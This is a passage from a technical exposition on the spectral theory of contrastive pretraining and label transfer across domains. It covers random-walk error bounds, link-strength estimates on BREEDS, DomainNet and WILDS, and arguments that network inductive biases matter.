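#### Why the walk can't be too long

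A long walk can also reach a wrong class by an indirect route. Suppose the collection has a fifth cluster of blurred close-ups of fur. Each Bulldog view sends 0.1% of its weight to Brittanys, none to Persians and 10% to the close-ups, while each close-up sends 10% of its weight to Persians. After one step from a Bulldog, the walk has a 0.001 chance of being at a Brittany and no chance of being at a Persian. After two steps the chances are about 0.002 and 0.01, so the classifier with t = 2 would label the Bulldog a cat.

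The requirement that η be at least 8δ² rules this out. A route through another cluster involves two crossings, each with probability at most δ, so its probability is at most about δ². In this example δ is at least 0.2, so 8δ² is at least 0.32, far more than the η of 0.001.

HaoChen and colleagues prove the general result by induction on the number of steps. For a target view x of class i and a wrong class j, the lead is the chance of ending in source class i minus the chance of ending in source class j. They assume that the lead is never negative for views in x's cluster when l steps remain, then show that x's lead is positive with l + 1 steps by considering where the first step can go.

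| First step from x | Chance of this step | Lowest lead from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right source class | At least η | 1 − 2lδ | At least η(1 − 2lδ) |
| Source class j | At most η/8 | −1 | At least −η/8 |
| Same target cluster | Any | 0 | At least 0 |
| Anywhere else | At most δ | −lδ | At least −lδ² |

The terms containing lδ bound the chance of crossing between clusters during the remaining l steps. If l is at most η/(8δ²), then lδ² is at most η/8, and 2lδ is at most 1/4 because η can't exceed δ. Adding the contributions gives a lead of at least η(1 − 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8) = η/2. The induction starts with no steps remaining, when every target view has a lead of zero.

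The ceiling t ≤ η/(8δ²) keeps indirect routes from outweighing direct ones. Over t steps, the chance of a direct crossing to the right source class grows roughly in proportion to tη, while the chance of a route with two crossings grows in proportion to t²δ². In the breed example, the ceiling allows 18 steps, but the lead keeps growing until about t = 250 because the graph is symmetrical and its indirect routes do little harm. The ceiling is lower than that because it must also cover graphs in which most indirect routes lead to the wrong class.

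### The first error bound

The first theorem combines the walk's lead with the error from the missing features. It uses the loss with σ = 2, whose features describe a walk that has an extra 1/2 chance of staying put at each step. This halves the guaranteed lead to η/4. Each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − λ_{k+1}/2, and the classifier can misclassify a target view only if the error outweighs the lead.

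If relative expansion holds and the source isn't vastly more common than the target, then for any t from 1 to η/(8δ²),

target error ≤ C · r/(δ²λ_{k+1}²) · exp(−tλ_{k+1}/2),

where C is a constant. A second form replaces λ_{k+1} with κ, the connectivity inside clusters. If we take any part of a cluster with at most half the cluster's weight, at least a share κ of the part's edge weight must go to the rest of the cluster. With k at least 2m and t at its ceiling,

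target error ≤ C · r/(δ²κ⁴) · exp(−C′ηκ²/δ²),

where C′ is another constant. The replacement works because λ_{m+1} is at least κ²/2, by Cheeger's inequality applied to each cluster in turn.

Weaker links between clusters can make this guarantee stronger. With λ_{k+1} = 1/3, the first form of the bound exceeds 100,000 for the breed example, even without the constant C, which is too large to be informative. Dividing all the links between breeds by ten raises the ceiling on the walk's length from 18 steps to 184 and lowers the bound to about 0.00001. This happens because η falls by a factor of ten but δ² falls by a factor of 100, so the walk can run longer and reduce the missing part further before indirect routes become a problem.

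This improvement depends on the network finding the exact minimum of the loss over the whole population. As in the four-node graph, small errors in training matter more when the links are weak. HaoChen and colleagues say they can extend the theorems to finite samples, but the bounds above don't include that error.

### When links are right only on average

In the first theorem, every target view must have a direct link to its own class in the source. This is a demanding requirement, since an unusual photo of a Bulldog may share no views with any Brittany. HaoChen and colleagues' second theorem needs the links to be right only on average. For each target class, the average expansion to the right source class must be at least τδ² and at least τ times the expansion to any wrong source class, where τ is a large number. Then, with k at least 2m and t of the order of log(1/δ)/κ²,

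target error ≤ C · r · log²(1/δ) / (τκ⁸).

In the proof, the walk first spreads through the target cluster. After enough steps, its chance of crossing to the source is close to the cluster's average, even if the starting view has no direct link to the source. The bound falls in proportion to 1/τ rather than exponentially because the average condition allows a small group of target views to have strong links to the wrong class, and the classifier may get all of them wrong.

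The second bound is informative only when the links between clusters are extremely weak. Since the average expansion can't exceed δ, τ can't exceed 1/δ. With two classes and κ = 1/2, the bound can fall below 1 only if δ is less than about 0.000016, even ignoring the constant C. In the published version, HaoChen and colleagues say τ must be much larger than r · log²(1/δ) when κ is a constant.

#### Parts of the target that no label can reach

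The second theorem also requires each cluster to be well connected internally. Suppose 5% of Bulldog views link only to one another. The average expansion from Bulldogs to Brittanys falls from 0.1% to 0.095%, so the average condition may still hold, but a walk from the isolated views never reaches the source. With exact features, these views have an inner product of 0 with every source view, so preconditioned feature averaging gives them a score of 0 for every class. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights does the same, because its weights are a combination of source features. More source labels wouldn't help. The first theorem already rules out this case by requiring every target view to have a direct link to the source.

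Target views without direct links to the source can still get the right label if other target views connect them to it, as in Shen and colleagues' ring of eight inputs. Qu and Xie used their version of the ring to show that these indirect links also matter when someone designs an augmentation to connect the domains. The augmentation still left some target inputs out of reach without pretraining, but with pretraining, labels only had to reach part of the target and could then spread through links within it.

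Qu and Xie applied the same idea to astronomy, where labels come mainly from bright, nearby objects. Their augmentation simulates how each labelled object would look if it were farther away. Pretraining then connects the simulated objects to faint ones that have no labels.

A third collection of unlabelled inputs can also connect the source and target, which Cai and colleagues call domain extrapolation. The source and target need not share any neighbours, as long as both lie inside the larger clusters of the third collection and those clusters are well connected. Their error bound has the same form as before, with an extra factor that grows if the third collection covers the source or target thinly.

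### Results on BREEDS

HaoChen and colleagues tested preconditioned feature averaging on two tasks from BREEDS, a benchmark made from ImageNet. In each task, the source and target domains contain the same broad classes but different types within each class. They pretrained a network with the spectral contrastive loss on unlabelled images from both domains for 800 epochs. They compared preconditioned feature averaging with an ordinary linear probe, using the same features and source labels for both. The table gives the percentage of target images that each method classified correctly.

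| Classifier | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Averaging, t = 1 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Averaging, t = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |

Simple class averages were less accurate than the linear probe on the source but much more accurate on the target. A probe trained to fit the source as closely as possible can use any feature that separates the source classes, including features that cause errors on the target. The further gain at t = 2 fits the argument for giving more weight to large eigenvalues. HaoChen and colleagues trained the linear probe without a penalty on large weights, although Shen and colleagues' theorem requires one, so a better-tuned probe might have narrowed the gap.

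The experiment is stronger evidence for the classifier than for the theorems. HaoChen and colleagues didn't measure δ, κ or η for these images, and results for t = 1 and t = 2 aren't enough to tell whether accuracy eventually falls as the ceiling suggests. They did use the features that entered the loss, as the theory requires, instead of those from an earlier part of the network, and they report that this significantly improved performance.

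They also note that their result on Entity-30 is better than that of Shen and colleagues, who had compared many methods. In 2021, Cai and colleagues had reported 72.6% on Entity-30 with FixMatch, which trains a classifier to give the same answer for weakly and strongly altered versions of an image. In the same experiment, DANN reached 61.0% and training on the source alone reached 56.7%. Cai and colleagues retrained networks that had been pretrained with a different method, SwAV, so the comparison with 65.1% doesn't show which way of spreading labels is better.

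### Later extensions

The theorems assume that every target class has a counterpart in the source. The classifier always chooses one of the r source classes, so one trained on dogs and cats would label a picture of a horse "dog" or "cat". *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) extends the spectral analysis to unlabelled collections that also contain new classes. The aim is to classify examples of known classes correctly, even when they come from a different domain, and to reject examples of new classes.

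Another limitation is that the pretraining data must include the target domain. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) considers tasks whose classes are distributed differently from those in the pretraining data. It extends earlier theory about classifiers that use class means, as preconditioned feature averaging does when t = 1.

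## Does measured connectivity predict transfer on real images?

According to the theorems, labels should spread to an unlabelled domain when links across domains lead to the right class more often than to a wrong one. In 2022, Shen and colleagues tried to measure these links in DomainNet and in two BREEDS tasks, Living-17 and Entity-30. The version of DomainNet they used shows 40 classes of object as photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. In the BREEDS tasks, one domain might show gibbons and the other gorillas for the class "ape".

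### Link strength as a classifier's error

Two real photographs almost never share a view, so instead of counting shared views, Shen and colleagues estimated link strength from how often a network confuses two groups of pictures. Each group came from a single class and domain, such as clock sketches or clock photos. They trained the network to tell which group an augmented picture came from and used its error rate on new pictures as the estimate, because groups that often look alike after augmentation are hard to tell apart. Groups that differ only in domain give an estimate of p_D, groups that differ only in class give p_C, and groups that differ in both give p_DC.

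They repeated the measurement inside the features of pretrained networks, using a linear classifier. One network was trained with SwAV, a contrastive method that sorts views into clusters and trains the network to put both views of a picture in the same cluster. The table gives average errors in percent.

| Collection | What the classifier used | p_D | p_C | p_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Raw pictures | 36.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
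| Living-17 | SwAV features | 12.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Living-17 | DANN features | 18.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DomainNet | Raw pictures | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| DomainNet | Fine-tuned CLIP | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| DomainNet | SwAV features | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| DomainNet | DANN features | 13.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

p_DC is the smallest in every row, as the block model theorem requires, although in DANN's features on Living-17 it is only 0.06 points smaller than p_C.

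The absolute values mean much less. For two equally common groups, the lowest possible error is half the share of views they have in common. If 25.1% were the lowest possible error, about half the views of a clock sketch could just as well be views of a butterfly photo. Most of this error must come from the classifier, which learned from only two small groups of pictures. Shen and colleagues warned that the raw-picture figures may be too high. When they started from CLIP, an encoder pretrained on captioned pictures from the web, the error fell to 0.5%. The order of p_D and p_C also reversed, possibly because captions describe what a picture shows more often than its style.

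Photographs and paintings are an exception that is lost in the averages. Their p_DC is 28.1%, but the error between different classes of photograph is only 24.5%. The pair satisfies p_C > p_DC only because p_C averages that error with the corresponding 33.7% for paintings. Yet labels transferred better from paintings to photographs than for any other pair in DomainNet.

### Target accuracy in the 2022 experiments

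To test transfer, Shen and colleagues pretrained a network with SwAV on unlabelled pictures from both domains and then trained it on the source labels. They compared it with DANN and with SENTRY, a self-training method in which a model trains on its own predictions. The table gives the percentage of target pictures that each method classified correctly. The DomainNet column averages over the 12 source-target pairs formed from its four domains. Supervised training and DANN used the same strong augmentations as SwAV. The SENTRY row gives the better of two versions for each collection.

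| Method | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the source | 37.68 | 63.29 | 52.52 |
| DANN | 45.81 | 71.29 | 57.52 |
| SENTRY | 31.58 | 75.53 | 58.90 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.91 | 75.12 | 62.03 |
| Contrastive pretraining, extra domains | 51.73 | 82.00 | 65.90 |

Without extra data, contrastive pretraining roughly matched the best competitor on DomainNet and Living-17 and was three points ahead on Entity-30. But SENTRY, one of the competitors, beat contrastive pretraining on both Living-17 (79.2%) and Entity-30 (63.5%) when Shen and colleagues used the point in its training with the highest source accuracy. They also gave the competitors an advantage by choosing those methods' settings using target accuracy, while they chose the settings for SwAV, the contrastive method, once and without labels.

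Varying the pretraining data is more informative about the theory than ranking the methods. On Living-17, pretraining on source pictures alone gave 62.7% accuracy, no better than supervised training without pretraining. Pretraining on target pictures alone gave 70.4%, and pretraining on both gave 75.1%. Entity-30 showed the same pattern, with 52.3%, 60.3% and 62.0% in the same order. So the benefit came from including target pictures in the graph, not from contrastive training itself.

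Adding unlabelled pictures from further domains raised accuracy by another four to seven points. On DomainNet, this meant pretraining once on all four domains. The six pairs that already included photographs gained less than three points each, while the six without photographs gained between 8 and 17. For transfer from clip art to paintings, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 41.7%. Photographs may connect the other styles, as a third collection does in Cai and colleagues' theory of domain extrapolation. They may also just be good training material, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

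The theorems cover a linear probe on frozen features, but Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on source labels for every dataset except Entity-30.

### Fitting accuracy to the link ratios

Shen and colleagues then asked whether the estimated links explain why some DomainNet pairs transfer better than others. They fitted the formula

target accuracy ≈ (p_D/p_DC)^a · (p_C/p_DC)^b

to the 12 pairs. Some targets are harder than others, so they replaced each accuracy with its gain over the worst source for the same target. The best exponents were a = 14.9 and b = 2.7, with an R² of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Two other contrastive methods, MoCo-V2 and MoCo-V3, gave similar exponents and R² values of 0.79 and 0.60. For DANN and SENTRY the average was 0.21.

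Two exponents fitted to 12 pairs can't establish much, and the 12 pairs contain less information than their number suggests. The estimate of p_D/p_DC is the same in both directions, so it takes only six values. For each of the four targets, one source is the worst by definition, so four of the 12 gains don't show how large a gain should be. Shen and colleagues didn't test the formula on any pairs outside the fit. The MoCo results use the same pairs and link estimates, so they aren't independent confirmation.

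The exponent of 14.9 is another reason for caution. The ratios p_D/p_DC for raw pictures all lie between 1.04 and 1.20, but raising them to this power makes the predicted gains vary eightfold. For photographs and sketches, increasing the estimate of p_D by one percentage point would nearly double the predicted gain. The formula also does not come from the theory, since the block model's error bound depends on the differences p_D − p_DC and p_C − p_DC, not on powers of ratios.

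We can check this without any fitting by ranking the sources for each target by p_D/p_DC and comparing the ranking with accuracy. Each cell gives the source, its ratio and SwAV's accuracy on the target.

| Target | Highest ratio | Middle | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Paintings, 1.20: 67.1% | Clip art, 1.09: 57.1% | Sketches, 1.05: 55.5% |
| Paintings | Photographs, 1.20: 54.6% | Sketches, 1.05: 35.0% | Clip art, 1.04: 25.1% |
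| Clip art | Photographs, 1.09: 53.3% | Sketches, 1.09: 40.6% | Paintings, 1.04: 33.0% |
| Sketches | Clip art, 1.09: 34.3% | Paintings, 1.05: 39.6% | Photographs, 1.05: 43.8% |

For three targets, the ranking by ratio matches the ranking by accuracy exactly. For sketches it is exactly reversed.

Even the three successes are only weak evidence for the theory, though they are compatible with it. Plain supervised training with strong augmentations, which uses no target pictures, ranks the sources for paintings, clip art and sketches in the same order as SwAV does. Photographs seem to be a good source and clip art a poor one whatever the method, and the link ratio may partly reflect that. The two methods rank the sources differently only when photographs are the target, and there SwAV's order agrees with the ratios.

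### Removing the pictures between the domains

Changing the links experimentally gives more convincing evidence than comparing domains that differ in many ways. For each class in Living-17, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. Pictures near the classifier's boundary resemble the other domain, so they should contribute most to p_D. The researchers removed these pictures and pretrained on the ones classified with the most confidence. For comparison, they also pretrained on random subsets of the same size and on the pictures nearest the boundary.

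At all five subset sizes, removing the pictures between the domains gave the lowest target accuracy, 4 to 16 points below the random subsets. The theory predicts this if those pictures connect source and target.

Shen and colleagues ran the experiment on only four of the 17 classes, because the classifier's accuracy at telling the domains apart was no better than 70% for the other 13. The pictures it classified confidently may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as showing a typical habitat or a plain background, and a network might learn less from them for that reason. Still, of the three tests in the 2022 paper, this one comes closest to showing that links between domains cause transfer.

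### Separate directions for class and domain

Shen and colleagues also checked whether class and domain vary along perpendicular directions in SwAV's features, as they do in the four-node graph. They trained one linear classifier to recognise classes in the source, another to recognise them in the target and a third to recognise the domain. They compared the classifiers' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

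| Classifiers compared | Living-17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Source classes and target classes | 0.397 | 0.187 |
| Source classes and domain | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Target classes and domain | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The class and domain directions are almost perpendicular, but so are most pairs of directions in a space with many dimensions. The network, a ResNet-50, produces 2,048 features, and two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018. The low values therefore show that the domain classifier is no more aligned with the class classifiers than it would be by chance. The theory requires this, but many other accounts of the features would predict the same values.

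The similarity between source and target classifiers is more informative because its two values, 0.397 and 0.187, are far above chance. Both are still far below 1, the value in the ideal four-node graph. Training the whole network on source labels raised the DomainNet value from 0.187 to 0.264.

### Failures on field data

DomainNet and BREEDS are research collections with clearly defined domains. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested similar methods on data from practical applications. The iWildCam task is to identify species in pictures from new automatic wildlife cameras, and the Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. The FMoW task is to classify land use in satellite images taken after 2013, and the PovertyMap task is to predict the wealth of places in countries with no training labels.

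The table compares SwAV contrastive pretraining with supervised training on the source. The iWildCam score weights rare and common species equally, the FMoW score is accuracy in the worst region, and the PovertyMap score is a correlation.

| Dataset | Supervised | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 |

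Pretraining helped greatly with tumours and slightly with land use, but not with wildlife or poverty. Repeated runs on iWildCam, the wildlife dataset, varied by one or two points, so we can't conclude that pretraining hurt performance there.

The iWildCam result has a simple explanation in terms of the graph, which is that the unlabelled data included no pictures from the target cameras. Sagawa and colleagues had 819,120 unlabelled wildlife pictures, all from 3,215 other cameras. The theorems assume that the population the network trains on includes the target, and pretraining without target pictures didn't help in Shen and colleagues' experiments either. But the unlabelled pictures did contain useful information that contrastive pretraining failed to extract. When Sagawa and colleagues gave a supervised network the true labels for these pictures, its score on the target cameras rose to 44.0.

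A lack of target images can't explain the PovertyMap result, because the unlabelled data included images from the target countries. Unlike the other tasks, PovertyMap requires predicting a number rather than a class, and its images have seven colour channels instead of three. Standard augmentations may work poorly on such images.

#### Are weak links to blame?

Qu and Xie instead attributed the wildlife result to a narrow violation of p_C > p_DC in their link estimates. They also estimated the links for AstroClassification, where a model identifies astronomical objects from changes in their brightness. The estimates were 0.287 for p_D, 0.159 for p_C and 0.097 for p_DC, which comfortably satisfy both conditions. Pretraining raised target accuracy on this task from 61.3% to 67.8%.

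This agrees with the block model but not with HaoChen and colleagues' condition, which compares only same-class and different-class links across domains. By that condition iWildCam looks better than Camelyon17, with a p_D/p_DC ratio of 1.53 against 1.05. The formula that Shen and colleagues fitted to DomainNet also predicts a gain for iWildCam about 100 times the gain for Camelyon17. In fact Camelyon17 gained 26 points and iWildCam less than one. The formula was never meant to compare datasets, but this failure shows how little it can be trusted outside the pairs used to fit it.

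The difference in gains also has a cause unrelated to links. Qu and Xie's supervised baseline for Camelyon17 used no augmentation and reached 65.2%. Sagawa and colleagues' baseline reached 82.0% with augmentation, including random colour changes that imitate differences in tissue staining. Against this higher baseline, the gain from pretraining is only about nine points.

### Adding the missing links during fine-tuning

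Whatever the cause, Qu and Xie's remedy, Connect Later, worked. It combines ordinary pretraining with their targeted augmentations: pasted backgrounds for wildlife, simulated distance for astronomy and varied stain colours for tumours. A fourth task, Redshifts, is to predict an object's redshift, a measure of its distance. The table shows performance on the target. The Redshifts figure is an error, so lower is better.

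| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | AstroClassification | Redshifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 0.320 |
| With pretraining | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 | 0.277 |
| With targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 | 0.286 |
| With both (Connect Later) | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 0.247 |

AstroClassification behaves most like Qu and Xie's version of the ring of eight inputs, which needed both steps. Pretraining alone gained 6.6 points and the augmentation alone gained 6.3, but together they gained 18.6. The astronomy networks learned by filling in hidden measurements, not by contrastive training, so the result supports the general idea more than the spectral theory.

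On iWildCam, by contrast, the augmentation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Pretraining adds 0.8 points with or without it, as we would expect from a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than on wildlife pictures.

Broader pretraining reduced the problem. Qu and Xie fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on the same labelled wildlife pictures, and it scored 42.8 on the target cameras. Targeted augmentation raised this to 44.2, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the smaller network. The same architecture without pretraining scored 7.8. CLIP differs from the ImageNet network in size, architecture, training method and data, so the comparison doesn't show that better links were responsible.

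#### New estimates in 2025

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, replaced the hand-designed augmentations with a general one that blends each labelled picture with a picture from another domain. It mixes both the pixels and the amplitude spectra, which record how strongly coarse and fine patterns occur in each picture. Mixing the amplitudes preserves much of the shape information because it does not change the phase of the spectrum, where that information lies. After the usual pretraining, the method raised the iWildCam score from 31.2 to 36.3 and Camelyon17 accuracy from 91.4% to 96.3%. It also improved results on bird calls, from 30.1 to 38.3, and on galaxies photographed by a different telescope, from 49.5% to 62.3%.

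Wang and colleagues estimated link strengths the same way Shen and colleagues did. The table lists their figures beside Qu and Xie's from 2024. RandAugment is a standard set of random distortions.

| Dataset | Augmentation | p_D | p_C | p_DC | p_D/p_DC | p_C/p_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 2024 estimate | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| iWildCam | None | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
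| iWildCam | RandAugment | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | Pasted backgrounds | 0.254 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 4.03 | 0.49 |
| iWildCam | Blending | 0.212 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 4.16 | 0.59 |
| Camelyon17 | 2024 estimate | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Camelyon17 | None | 0.015 | 0.189 | 0.002 | 7.50 | 94.5 |
| Camelyon17 | RandAugment | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.114 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Camelyon17 | Stain colours | 0.029 | 0.116 | 0.004 | 7.25 | 29.0 |
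| Camelyon17 | Blending | 0.120 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 40.0 | 24.3 |

The estimated link strengths depend so heavily on the augmentation that a dataset has no single set of them. For Camelyon17, p_D/p_DC ranges from about 1 to 40 across augmentations. Some of the most extreme ratios have a p_DC of 0.002 to 0.004, so a few more classifier errors would change them a lot.

The iWildCam rows are nevertheless relevant to the disagreement between the block model and the later theorems. Pasted backgrounds and blending both leave p_C well below p_DC, a larger violation than the one Qu and Xie blamed for the failure of pretraining. Yet these two augmentations give the best target scores and have by far the highest p_D/p_DC. This pattern favours HaoChen and colleagues' condition, but only indirectly. Wang and colleagues applied the augmentations after pretraining, so they changed the labelled examples without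 changing the graph whose eigenvectors the network had learned.

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* measures connectivity without training a classifier.

This 2025 paper treats the pictures of one class as nodes and joins any two whose features are closer than a threshold. It then finds the smallest threshold that connects the whole class and rescales it by the mean and spread of the distances, so a lower score means better connectivity. On PACS, a collection of photographs and artworks, pretrained features scored 0.54 and features from ordinary supervised training scored 1.37. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in several styles, the scores were 0.49 and 2.85. The paper uses the gap between the two scores to explain why accuracy gains differ between datasets. Two datasets are too few to support this claim well, and a single unusual picture can determine the threshold.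 The score also leaves out links to wrong classes, which the theorems depend on.

### The gap between source and target probes

If labels transferred perfectly, a probe trained on source labels would do as well on the target as one trained on target labels. Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, compared the two on frozen features and found a significant gap. Probes trained on target labels did about 14 points better on features from contrastive pretraining than on features from networks without it, so pretraining had improved the features themselves. But probes trained on source labels didn't get the full benefit of that improvement.

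Self-training recovered part of it. Across eight datasets with a shift between source and target, the average target accuracies were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the source | 48.9% |
| Self-training | 57.0% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4% |
| Contrastive pretraining, then self-training | 67.6% |

Adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points on seven of the datasets and by 2.4 points on the eighth, a shift between two collections of small photographs. On Living-17, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 82.2%. Without a shift, when a random tenth of the source images were labeled and the test images also came from the source, the average gain was only 0.8 points. Self-training raised the accuracy of probes trained on source labels but hardly changed that of probes trained on target labels, so it mainly made better use of the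 features rather than improving them.

#### A model with a misleading feature

Garg and colleagues explain these results with a small model. Each input has an invariant part, which indicates the class in both domains, and a spurious part, which indicates the class only in the source. In their main example, the invariant part has a component of +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. The spurious part consists of 20 numbers, which in the source all equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other. In the target, they are random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

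Supervised training on the source gives the invariant component a weight of 0.5 and the spurious component a weight of √20, or about 4.5. On a target input, the invariant component adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 towards the right class, while the spurious component adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the classifier is right only about 52% of the time. Self-training can't fix this, because the classifier's labels for the target mostly follow the noise, and training on them increases the weight on the spurious component.

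Contrastive pretraining gives self-training a better starting point. The augmentation in the model multiplies every number by its own random factor between 0 and 1. In the target, the spurious part is already noise and the augmentation makes it vary more, so the learned features favour the invariant part. In the source, the 20 spurious numbers all agree, and their combined value survives the augmentation well enough to remain in the features. A probe trained on source labels still uses that value, so target accuracy improves but stays below the best possible. The probe now labels target examples correctly often enough for self-training to reduce the remaining weight on the spurious part, and accuracy in the simulation becomes nearly perfect.

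Without a shift, the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the test examples, so a model can learn from them which features to use, and self-training has little left to correct. The proofs assume strong noise in the target and a conveniently chosen invariant direction, but the methods ranked the same in simulations without the second assumption.

Garg and colleagues present the gap as evidence against the assumptions of Shen and colleagues and of HaoChen and colleagues. They argue that real augmentations may not hide spurious features well enough to give the graph the right links. Part of the gap may instead come from how people fit the probe. On Living-17 and Entity-30, HaoChen and colleagues' preconditioned feature averaging beat an ordinary linear probe by 17 to 19 points with the same features and source labels.

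## Are real augmentation graphs connected, or does the network supply the links?

Every guarantee so far depends on different original inputs sharing augmented views. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that real augmentations may produce almost no shared views. Since contrastive learning works anyway, the paper concludes that the network's architecture and training algorithm must explain part of its success.

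### Shuffling the features of separate originals

If augmentation never turns two different originals into the same view, each original's views form a separate piece of the graph. With n originals, the Laplacian then has n eigenvalues equal to 0, and if the network has fewer than n features, the loss doesn't favor one combination of pieces over another. The four-breed graph had the same problem at k = 2, where the features could group Brittanys with Persians.

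Saunshi and colleagues proved how bad the result can be for two classes of equal size and n equally likely originals. For any features a network might learn, there are others with a contrastive loss at least as low, from which even the best linear probe has an error of at least

1/2 − C · √(k · log n / n),

where C is a constant. With a million originals and 128 features, the constants in their proof put this error at 47% or more. The proof has three steps:

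1. Give all views of an original the same features, namely their average. This never raises the loss.
2. Shuffle the features among the originals, so that a photograph of a dog might receive those of a cat. The loss compares each original with itself and, equally often, with every other original, so shuffling leaves it unchanged.
3. Count the possibilities. There are almost 2ⁿ ways to distribute two equally common labels over the n sets of features, but a linear probe on k features can produce only about nᵏ labellings. If n is much larger than k, some shuffle leaves the labels far from anything a probe can produce.

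The argument covers both the spectral loss and the SimCLR loss. Averaging can violate a requirement that all features have the same length, so a second version of the lemma skips the first step. It instead assumes that augmentation chooses random transformations in the same way for every picture, as is the case with standard crops and colour changes.

To produce shuffled features, a network would have to learn an arbitrary pairing of images with features. Real networks may never do this, but the loss alone can't rule it out, as in the earlier example of images assigned to random points on a sphere. The ε/ρ² theorem is uninformative here because ρ is 0. The assumptions HaoChen and colleagues made about the network in 2021 don't help, because they don't favour a good minimiser over a shuffled one.

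### When views almost never coincide

A similar problem arises if a few views are shared. Let τ be the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when it has to name the original from a single view. Saunshi and colleagues proved that, for equally likely originals,

λ_{k+1} ≤ 2τ / (1 − k/n),

where λ_i is again the i-th smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. If τ is 0.005 and there are far more originals than features, λ_{k+1} is at most about 0.01.

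The bound follows from a random walk that goes from an original to one of its views, then to an original that could have produced that view. On average, the walk returns to its starting original with probability at least (1 − τ)², which is at least 1 − 2τ. The sum of these return probabilities over all n originals equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix. No eigenvalue exceeds 1 and at most n are non-zero, so the first n eigenvalues of the Laplacian add up to at most 2τn. The last n − k of these are each at least λ_{k+1}, which gives the bound.

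The 2021 guarantee can still be useful when λ_{k+1} is small, because mistaking one dog photograph for another counts towards τ but not towards ε, the chance of misreading the class. With λ_{k+1} = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, the probe disagrees with the correct labels on at most 0.4% of views, by the two-class argument. The larger difficulty is that the error bound has a second term when a network doesn't reach the exact minimum of the loss. This term is proportional to the excess loss divided by the square of a gap between eigenvalues. The gap can't exceed λ_{k+1}, so its square is at most 0.0001 in this example, and the bound is informative only if the excess loss is well below that.

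### A hypercube with 2⁵⁰ separate pieces

Saunshi and colleagues then constructed a population in which views never coincide but contrastive learning can still succeed. Each original is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. The sign of a weighted sum of the first ten numbers determines the class. Augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1.

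The population graph has 2⁵⁰ separate pieces (about a million billion), even though this augmentation looks ideal because it alters only what is irrelevant to the class. Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so each view can be traced to exactly one original.

The table compares several sets of features. Saunshi and colleagues constructed the first two by hand and trained the others on 50,000 examples. Adam is a common training algorithm, and weight decay penalizes large weights in the network.

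| Features | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Two sets of features reach the same low loss, but one classifies no better than chance. Among the trained networks, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy. Weight decay raises the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points while hardly changing its loss, so architecture isn't the only influence on accuracy. The comparison slightly favors weight decay, because its strength was chosen by its effect on accuracy.

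The linear network succeeds because it can use only the 50 numbers and weighted sums of them. The first ten are identical in both views of a positive pair, so each behaves like an eigenvector with a Laplacian eigenvalue of 0. For each of the other 40, the average product across a positive pair is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, which gives an eigenvalue of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. For a linear network, the list of eigenvalues therefore has ten zeros and then jumps to 1/4, so ten features are enough to hold all the information about the class. For an unrestricted network, the list has 2⁵⁰ zeros, so there is no jump after the tenth.

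Saunshi and colleagues turned this into a theorem for networks that are linear in some fixed set of features. The theorem replaces the graph's eigenvalues with those of the restricted problem. It also measures excess loss relative to the best such network, so a linear network's loss no longer has to be close to 4.939. When one of the ten numbers alone determines the class, the probe's error is at most 320 times this excess.

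### Photographs with a hidden serial number

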